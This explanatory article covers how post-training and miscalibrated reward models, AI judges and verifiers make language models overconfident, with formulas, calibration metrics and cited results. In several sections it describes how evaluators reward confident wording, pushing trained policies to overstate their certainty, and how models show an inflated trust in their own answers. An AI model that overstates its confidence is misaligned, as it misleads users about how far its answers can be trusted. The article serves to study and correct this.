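# How miscalibrated evaluator confidence produces overconfident trained policies

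## How evaluators train a model, and what calibration means

Developers train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate written demonstrations. In the next stage, the model, which researchers call the policy, produces responses, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The evaluator may be a human rater, a reward model (a second network that predicts which responses people prefer), another language model acting as an AI judge, or a verifier, which checks a response against a reference answer or a set of tests. Evaluators make mistakes, including mistakes about their own certainty or the certainty a response expresses.

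A policy may answer a question wrongly and say it is 9 out of 10 sure. If it says 2 instead for the same answer, its stated confidence fits the wrong answer better, but some reward models give the response a lower score. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in reward models that other researchers had released for general use. Training on such scores pushes a policy towards stating high confidence. The size of this effect, and whether it explains much of the overconfidence that language models show, depend on how the scores enter training and on what one means by confidence.

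### The training loop

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes one turn of the loop. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the policy generates a response to it. The reward model turns the response into a single number. A frozen copy of the policy, saved before this stage began, computes how probable the same text was at the outset. The program combines the score with this comparison and adjusts the policy's weights slightly, then moves on to the next batch, often for thousands of batches or more. In its simplest form the adjustment is

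$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the weights and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to $y$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so that $y$ becomes more probable. The factor $A$, the advantage, measures how far the response scored above or below what the policy usually gets. A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. It can influence the policy only through the score.

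In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, write it:

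$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $y_w$ the response the rater picked, and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula. The size of a difference determines the reward model's confidence that people will prefer one response to the other.

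A policy that simply maximised these rewards could wander into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy's objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy $\pi$ matches the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as they diverge. Developers choose the term's strength, $\beta$, and often make it small. Leng and colleagues, for example, started with 0.01 for a Llama policy and 0.05 for a Mistral policy.

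Experiments on this subject often use three algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples responses, estimates advantages with an additional network, and clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability so that no single step changes the policy too much. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the additional network and instead samples several responses to one prompt and compares each with the rest of the group. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the human comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling. This works because the penalised objective has an exact solution, which lets one compute a reward from the policy as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, up to a constant that cancels in every comparison. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the common name for this quantity, the implicit reward. A DPO policy is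 therefore also a reward model, and one can test it for the same faults.

Training for mathematics and code usually replaces the reward model with a verifier, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier scores a response 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. Lambert notes that many developers switch off the KL penalty in this setting. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also switched it off in the experiments described below, so nothing in the objective held the policy near the starting model.

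### Calibration and how to measure it

A forecaster is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If fewer are right, it is overconfident, and if more are, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it differs from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

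The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a policy answers ten questions. It gives five answers 90% confidence and gets four of them right. It gives the other five 60% confidence and gets two right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 90 − 80 = 10 points in the upper bin and 60 − 40 = 20 points in the lower bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Because the formula takes absolute values, a policy that was underconfident by the same amounts would also have an ECE of 0.15. A high ECE is therefore evidence of overconfidence only if confidence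 is also shown to be higher than accuracy.

A worse weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when the confidence scores give users no information about which answers to trust. Six of the ten answers above are right. If a policy gave each of the ten 60% confidence, they would all fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy match exactly, and the ECE would be zero.

The Brier score guards against this. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

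$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected score for reporting $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so a forecaster minimizes the expected score by reporting the true chance, $p=q$. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper.

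A further measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), ignores the size of the confidence values and looks only at their order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that one wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. The ten questions show how the measures come apart:

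| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (four right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 99% on the first five, 90% on the others | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.71 |

The constant forecast has the best ECE but is beaten on both other measures. The inflated forecast in the last row keeps its AUROC, since the order of the answers has not changed, while its ECE more than doubles. AUROC does not detect underconfidence either. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a model whose confidence never rises above one in a thousand but which still reaches a perfect AUROC. Using both measures therefore helps show how training has changed a policy's confidence. If training raises ECE and leaves AUROC unchanged, the confidence still ranks answers as well as it did before,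 but its scale is wrong, and a simple rescaling might repair it. If AUROC falls towards 0.5, the confidence has lost the information that separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Three places where a policy shows confidence

All these measures need a confidence value for each answer, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. The answer probability is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer. One can compute it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens (the words and word pieces that the policy produces one at a time) or estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the policy gives that answer. Stated confidence is a level that the policy writes out, such as "80%" or "8 out of 10". Hedging expresses confidence less precisely, through phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point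 out that users and downstream programs see only the text, so in practice they rely on stated confidence and hedging.

To test whether hedging is calibrated, we first have to translate it into numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its scale from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each phrase a range of values instead of a single number. This seems closer to how people use such words, though the values come from a panel of language models, not from readers.

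The three signals can vary independently. Damani and colleagues trained a policy on a verifier's verdicts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the policy's stated confidence and its answer probability had almost the same ECE, 0.37 and 0.36. But answer probability had an AUROC of 0.72, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong. The policy's output probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that its stated confidence lacked.

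Research on models' internals also suggests that a model assesses its confidence separately, after it has written the answer. If stated confidence were a readout of the answer's token probabilities, then interfering with the network at the position just before the answer, where it computes the first of those probabilities, should change the stated number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that this position has no causal role in the stated number. A linear predictor recovered only about 20% of the variation in confidence from activity there, compared with about 75% from activity just after the answer. If stated confidence and token probabilities do come from separate processes, training can change one without changing the other.

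Answer probability also depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its probability. The mean answer probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In eight combinations, the change of context reversed whether answer probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. The choice of ECE formula affected the comparison far less.

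Confidence is harder to measure in reasoning models. Damani and colleagues remark that their policy usually settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. By the answer line, the answer is close to certain given the preceding text, even if a fresh attempt could easily have ended differently. The token probability at that point can therefore differ widely from the answer's frequency over repeated attempts. A finding that training made a policy overconfident means little unless we know which signal the researchers measured, how they measured it, and whether they used the same method before and after training.

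Such comparisons are scarce for the most capable systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some. Much of the detailed evidence comes instead from open models with seven to nine billion parameters, which outsiders can train and inspect.

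### Two faults in an evaluator

People speak of an "overconfident reward model" in two senses, and the difference between them matters more than any other distinction here.

In one sense of miscalibration, the evaluator's own probabilities are too extreme. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. A reward model that puts the difference at 3 predicts that people will choose A 95% of the time. It ranks the responses correctly, so measuring only how often it picks the preferred response won't reveal the error. Calibration measures are designed to detect such errors of scale. An AI judge has the same fault if it assigns 99% confidence to verdicts that are right 80% of the time. A verifier that can only accept or reject cannot express doubt, so a wrong answer that it accepts earns the full reward.

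In the other sense, the evaluator gives higher scores to responses that sound sure, which is the fault in the opening example. This fault doesn't depend on how sure the evaluator itself is.

Either fault can occur without the other. If raters choose the more assertive of two equally wrong answers 70% of the time, a reward model that predicts 70% for such pairs is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of their choices, but it still gives the more assertive answer a higher score. Making its probabilities more accurate would not help, because the fault lies in the preferences it learned. Conversely, a reward model could give an answer the same score whether its stated confidence is "9 out of 10" or "2 out of 10" and still spread its scores for different answers much too widely.

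The two faults also affect a policy differently. A reward model scores text, which includes the policy's stated confidence and hedging but not its answer probabilities. An evaluator that favours confident wording can therefore directly reward a policy for writing a higher number or dropping an "I think", even if its answer probabilities stay the same. Scores that are too extreme can change the answer probabilities themselves, even if the evaluator doesn't favour confident wording. In the penalised objective, tripling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as cutting $\beta$ to a third, so inflated score differences hold the policy less closely to the starting model and let it put more probability on the highest-scoring answers. This change may or may not show in what the policy writes.

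These effects can combine. A small bonus for confident wording becomes a large one if the evaluator exaggerates all its score differences, and a policy that gives the same answer on every attempt may also start to say it is sure. Overconfidence can arise even without either fault. Damani and colleagues argue that a verifier that makes no mistakes still rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. We therefore need evidence on which evaluator fault affects which kind of policy confidence, how it does so, and how much overconfidence would remain if the evaluator had no faults.

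## How post-training changes a model's calibration

Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. It consists of supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations, usually followed by training on preferences or rewards. Researchers measure its effect on calibration by testing a pretrained model and its post-trained version on the same questions. In most published comparisons, the pretrained model's answer probabilities match its accuracy fairly well, while the post-trained model's are too extreme. The loss of calibration ranges from slight to severe, and some of it appears before any evaluator has scored a response.

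### The first measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured the answer probabilities of Anthropic's pretrained models on multiple-choice questions. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Calibration therefore depended on question format even before post-training.

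As a quick additional experiment, the same team tested policies that it had trained from these models with RLHF. Their calibration looked very poor, but a single adjustment largely repaired it. The adjustment, temperature scaling, raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. Suppose a policy gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each. At $T=2.5$, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, the leading option falls to about 68%. It still leads, so the policy picks the same answer and its accuracy does not change. The same temperature worked on three question sets. Kadavath and colleagues had expected some overconfidence, since reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward.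 They also warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the same comparison for a commercial model, again with answer probabilities. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after.

Outsiders could not repeat this test on most commercial models because the companies did not release token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) instead sampled ten answers to each question and used the fraction that gave the most common answer as that answer's probability. It compared this with the confidence the model stated when asked. For GPT-4, stated confidence had the lower ECE on all three question sets: 0.024 against 0.078 on trivia, 0.201 against 0.219 on science exams, and 0.350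 against 0.445 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. When the prompt asked for four candidate answers with a probability for each, the ECE of stated confidence fell to 0.056 on science exams and 0.198 on TruthfulQA.

The pattern had exceptions. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its answer probability on the science questions and slightly worse on TruthfulQA. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence had a lower ECE on all three sets, but on two of them it was less useful for deciding which answers to discard.

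These results leave open whether RLHF harms the calibration of stated confidence. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in models that had already gone through RLHF. Their before-and-after comparison covered only the answer probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which generally became less well calibrated. Kim and Kang, as described above, could also often reverse the ranking of the two signals by changing only the text that preceded the answer.

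### Why pretrained models start out calibrated

Pretrained models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to know how often their answers are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for open-ended questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 responses to a question and group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They take the fraction of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and count the model as right if that group's answer is right.

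Their argument starts from the loss that pretraining minimises, which is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. Take all the questions on which the model's leading answer has confidence $c$, and suppose that this answer is right with frequency $a$. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale. The expected loss changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\!\big(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\big) - a\tau,$$

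and the slope of this expression at $\tau=0$ is $c-a$. If the model is overconfident, so that $c>a$, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, a small positive one does. Only when $c=a$ is there nothing to gain. For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best correction lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version: a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss.

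A model trained for long enough on this loss should already have learned any correction that is easy to learn. This correction is easy only if the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how its possible answers will divide among meanings. The researchers tested this by training small add-on networks to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easy to predict tended to be well calibrated. The equivalence between calibration and loss is fully proved, but the theory's steps from easy learning to actual calibration rest on partial results and a plausible assumption.

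The theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after training on a different objective, such as DPO or a reward. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. The closest comparison was between three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

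Reasoning before the answer also disrupted calibration in both pretrained and post-trained models. Pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning became underconfident on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the alternatives. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition-style problems, so post-training does not push every policy towards overconfidence on every task.

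### Overconfidence without an evaluator

No evaluator scores a model's responses during supervised fine-tuning, so if calibration already worsens at this stage, errors in an evaluator's confidence cannot be the cause.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that supervised fine-tuning alone worsened calibration, making the models they tested overconfident. They fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on a public instruction dataset and measured answer probabilities on MMLU. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse, which weakens calibration on material unlike the training data.

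Huang and colleagues studied label smoothing as a remedy. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the next token in a demonstration a target probability of 1 and every other token a target of 0. Label smoothing instead spreads a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability evenly over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary, so the demonstrated token has a target of $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ and each of the others has $\varepsilon/K$. The loss then penalises near-certain predictions. Smoothing reduced calibration error with negligible effects on accuracy, but it helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model much more than the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. The researchers attribute this to the combination of a small network and a large vocabulary, which limits how concentrated the model's predictions can become.

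This seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison, in which the fine-tuned version stayed fairly well calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same proper scoring rule as pretraining, but that rule rewards accurate probabilities only on the training data. Instruction datasets consist largely of conversations and tasks, and a model can fit them well while its probabilities on exam questions become less accurate. The two studies also measured different things. Huang and colleagues read probabilities from multiple-choice options, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues counted meanings across sampled answers. The safest reading is that supervised fine-tuning can cause overconfidence by itself, by an amount that depends on the data and the test.

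### The chat format and a model's own answers

Post-trained models usually receive their input in a chat template, a fixed format that labels the user's text and the assistant's. Earlier comparisons often changed the template and the training at once. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two by testing six pretrained models on MMLU, then their post-trained versions with the same plain prompt, and then those versions with the chat template. The table gives the ECE of the answer probabilities.

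| Model | Pretrained, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. Adding the template raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1. The effect of post-training on calibration varied widely between models. Under the same plain prompt, it raised ECE more than ten times as much in Gemma 3 4B as in Llama 3.1 70B.

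The calibration of stated confidence got worse too. With the template, the average ECE of the models' stated percentages was about 0.61, against 0.39 for the pretrained models. These figures look much worse than those of Tian and colleagues, partly because the test was harsher. The researchers asked for a confidence in each of the four options separately, and three of the four were wrong, so a model that gives fairly high confidence to any answer it is shown will do badly.

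The researchers then placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation and asked how likely it was to be right. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own. Ratings in words, from "very low" to "very high", rose by the equivalent of 27 points. In a smaller test on GPT-5.2, the stated percentage rose by 11 points. Calibration was worse when the answer appeared as the assistant's, so users can improve it without retraining by presenting the model's answer as their own.

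Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model trusts whatever it appears to have generated. In the main experiment, they inserted each of the four options as the assistant's answer, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the effect comes from the label on the text and does not require the model to have produced it. It is still unclear which part of post-training creates this effect. An evaluator that rewards assistants for standing by their answers could create it, and so could demonstrations in which assistants rarely express doubt about their answers.

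### Stated confidence in recent commercial models

Companies rarely publish the pretrained versions of their strongest models, and their recent reports tend to omit calibration results. Outsiders can therefore usually measure these models' calibration only after post-training.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to state a probability with each answer to 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last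 with 0.367, and most of its answers carried a confidence either near 25% or above 80%.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options at random and states 25% confidence each time. This alone doesn't show that they are miscalibrated, because the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The constant 60% forecast in the earlier table was perfectly calibrated but scored 0.24. Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, however, is strong evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster's expected score is the average of $p(1-p)$, which can't exceed 0.25.

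The best models were instead underconfident, Claude Opus 4.6 in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% although they guessed right more often than that. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better at its standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at its low one (0.141). A post-trained model thus need not overstate its confidence, at least when a prompt asks for a probability. The test doesn't show whether the developers trained models to state probabilities well or whether that ability comes with general capability.

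Models look less well calibrated on harder factual questions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the original study of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in which stated confidence exceeded accuracy for every model tested. But the questions were chosen to be difficult for models of the time. Selecting questions that a model tends to get wrong lowers its accuracy more than its confidence, so some of the gap could appear even in a model that was calibrated on ordinary questions.

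### Repairing calibration after training

Adjusting the temperature, as Kadavath and colleagues did, has become the standard way to correct overconfident answer probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this use from the more familiar one, in which users set the temperature by hand to make a model's text more or less varied. For calibration, researchers fit the temperature to questions with known answers.

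*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares temperature scaling with a further round of training, called calibration-aware fine-tuning. This method trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions to give the correct option a high probability. The basic version uses the ordinary logarithmic loss with no calibration term, because adding an explicit penalty for ECE made little difference. In each table cell, the first number is the ECE on new questions from the three training datasets, and the second is the ECE on ARC-Challenge, which supplied no training questions.

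| Model | After DPO or RLHF | With temperature scaling | With calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu (DPO) | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B (RLHF) | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Temperature scaling cut calibration error by 40% to 60% on familiar datasets, but for Olmo and Mistral it transferred poorly to the new dataset. Fine-tuning usually did better, and it also slightly improved accuracy. A heavier version of fine-tuning, which also trained the models to predict the question text, raised accuracy on the familiar datasets to more than 80% for three of the four models, but their ECE was still 0.09 to 0.10, even with an explicit calibration penalty.

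The basic version's success fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, since a proper scoring rule restored calibration once the training data resembled the test data. It also limits what we can conclude from the label-smoothing study, since supervised fine-tuning can damage or repair calibration depending on what the model learns to imitate.

Other repairs need fewer labelled answers or allow finer adjustment. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the pretrained model's confidence to calibrate its post-trained version, without labelled answers. This reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for ordinary temperature scaling with labels. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF can shift calibration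 more for some tokens than for others. This improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods and kept the performance gains from RLHF.

If adjusting a single temperature can correct a policy's probabilities, training has probably preserved much of the information about uncertainty and distorted only its scale. The calibration curves of Kadavath and colleagues support this, because they compare confidence with accuracy at many levels, and the two matched fairly closely after the adjustment. A lower ECE alone would not be enough, since a temperature could also lower it by pulling the confidence of every answer towards the policy's average accuracy, without revealing which answers are wrong. In the Llama model that Tian and colleagues examined, however, RLHF generally also made answer probabilities less useful for picking out the reliable answers, and temperature scaling does little to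 reverse that. Calibration-aware fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the information survived training, since its 3,000 correct answers can teach the model something new.

Adjusting the temperature does not fix overconfident wording either. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised the temperature of language models to its maximum and found that they were still more likely to use phrases that express certainty than phrases that express doubt. A developer who corrects the answer probabilities may therefore leave the text that users read just as overconfident.

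### Why these comparisons do not identify the evaluator

The data, loss, prompt format and evaluator all change between a pretrained model and the released chat model. Any of these changes could be responsible when Gemma 3 4B's ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.42, and comparing the two models cannot separate their effects. Xiao and colleagues also deliberately picked four models with notably poor calibration and set aside Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests. Their starting figures are therefore little help in estimating how common the problem is.

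The Mistral series comes closer to isolating a cause, because it separates supervised fine-tuning from DPO. But the DPO step both introduces new data, preferences between responses, and replaces a proper scoring rule with a loss that is not one. Either change could make the policy overconfident even if every preference were correct. Tian and colleagues describe how this could happen in reinforcement learning, where the objective encourages a policy to put its probability on the most preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another 30%, a policy maximizes its expected reward for correctness by always giving the first, so it assigns 100% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

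To measure the evaluator's contribution, researchers need to change only the evaluator and keep the starting model, prompts and training algorithm the same. Leng and colleagues ran comparisons closer to this design with reward models. Without such a control, a rise in ECE after RLHF is equally compatible with an evaluator that overstates its confidence, one that favours confident wording, and one that makes no errors at all.

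## Why reward models and AI judges are overconfident

Reward models and AI judges often give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, even on familiar kinds of prompts. The training loss for reward models encourages this. AI judges are usually post-trained language models, so they probably inherit the overconfidence that post-training produces. How overconfident they appear also depends on how one measures their confidence.

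### Why reward differences grow too large

Let the margin $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ be the reward difference between the response the rater picked and the one the rater rejected. For each pair, training minimises the loss

$$\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - 1.$$

A larger margin always lowers the loss, which is 0.313 at a margin of 1, 0.049 at 3 and 0.002 at 6. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the loss as having an implicit target of 100% for every pair, which only an infinite margin could reach. Researchers first analysed this problem in DPO, but it applies equally to reward models.

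Once a reward model ranks every training pair as labeled, further training can still lower the loss by scaling up all the rewards, which increases the model's confidence without changing its rankings. Training stops after a finite number of steps, so the differences between rewards stay finite, but their size may reflect how long training lasted more than how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

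The labels make this worse because they hide disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. If the dataset held many raters' labels for this pair, the average loss would be

$$L(\Delta) = -0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad L'(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta) - 0.7.$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.7$, at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. But most datasets have too few labels per pair to show such a split, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judging with Confidence*. If the only label is "A wins", the second term disappears and no finite margin minimises the loss. A reward model that reaches a margin of 3 predicts that 95% of people will choose A, although only 70% would.

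A single label per pair hides disagreement between raters, but it causes overconfidence only if the network is flexible enough to fit individual labels. Suppose 1,000 similar pairs each have a label from one rater, with about 700 labels favouring the response that resembles A and about 300 favouring the other. A network that treats all the pairs alike cannot fit both groups, so it does best with a margin of 0.85. A network that can tell the pairs apart by incidental details can fit all 1,000 labels, and its margins can then grow without limit.

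One remedy is to change the training label. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a version of the loss in which the label can be any value between 0 and 1, averaged over several raters, so training moves the predicted probability towards the share of people who chose the response. Another remedy is to penalise near-certainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure, and adds a KL penalty to the reward model's own training. If $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the predicted probability and 1, the ordinary loss pushes the margin up in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the penalty pushes it down by an amount that grows as $1/\varepsilon$, so the best margin is finite even if every label agrees.

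### What reward scores reveal about confidence

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They applied the function $\sigma$ to its score for a single answer and read the result as the probability that the answer was correct. The test used 5,120 answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction following. The reward model predicted a probability of 0.90 where only 47% of the answers were correct, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455.

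This failure does not measure how far the margins have grown. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability. Subtracting 2.3 from every score would lower a sigmoid reading of 0.90 to 0.47 without changing any predicted preference. The reward model had also learned which responses people prefer, not which answers are correct.

Agnihotri and Kapoor corrected the readings with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers to labelled answers:

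$$p' = \sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $b$ shifts all the scores and $a$ stretches or compresses them. With 100 labels, the reward model's ECE on PPE fell to 0.073. Its AUROC was 0.708, which Platt scaling cannot improve when $a$ is positive. The corrected Brier score was 0.217, not far below the 0.249 from giving every answer a probability of 0.47. The scores therefore contained only modest information about correctness, even after the correction. On RM-Bench, a benchmark closer to its training format, the reward model chose the better response 95% of the time and had an ECE of 0.022 after the same correction.

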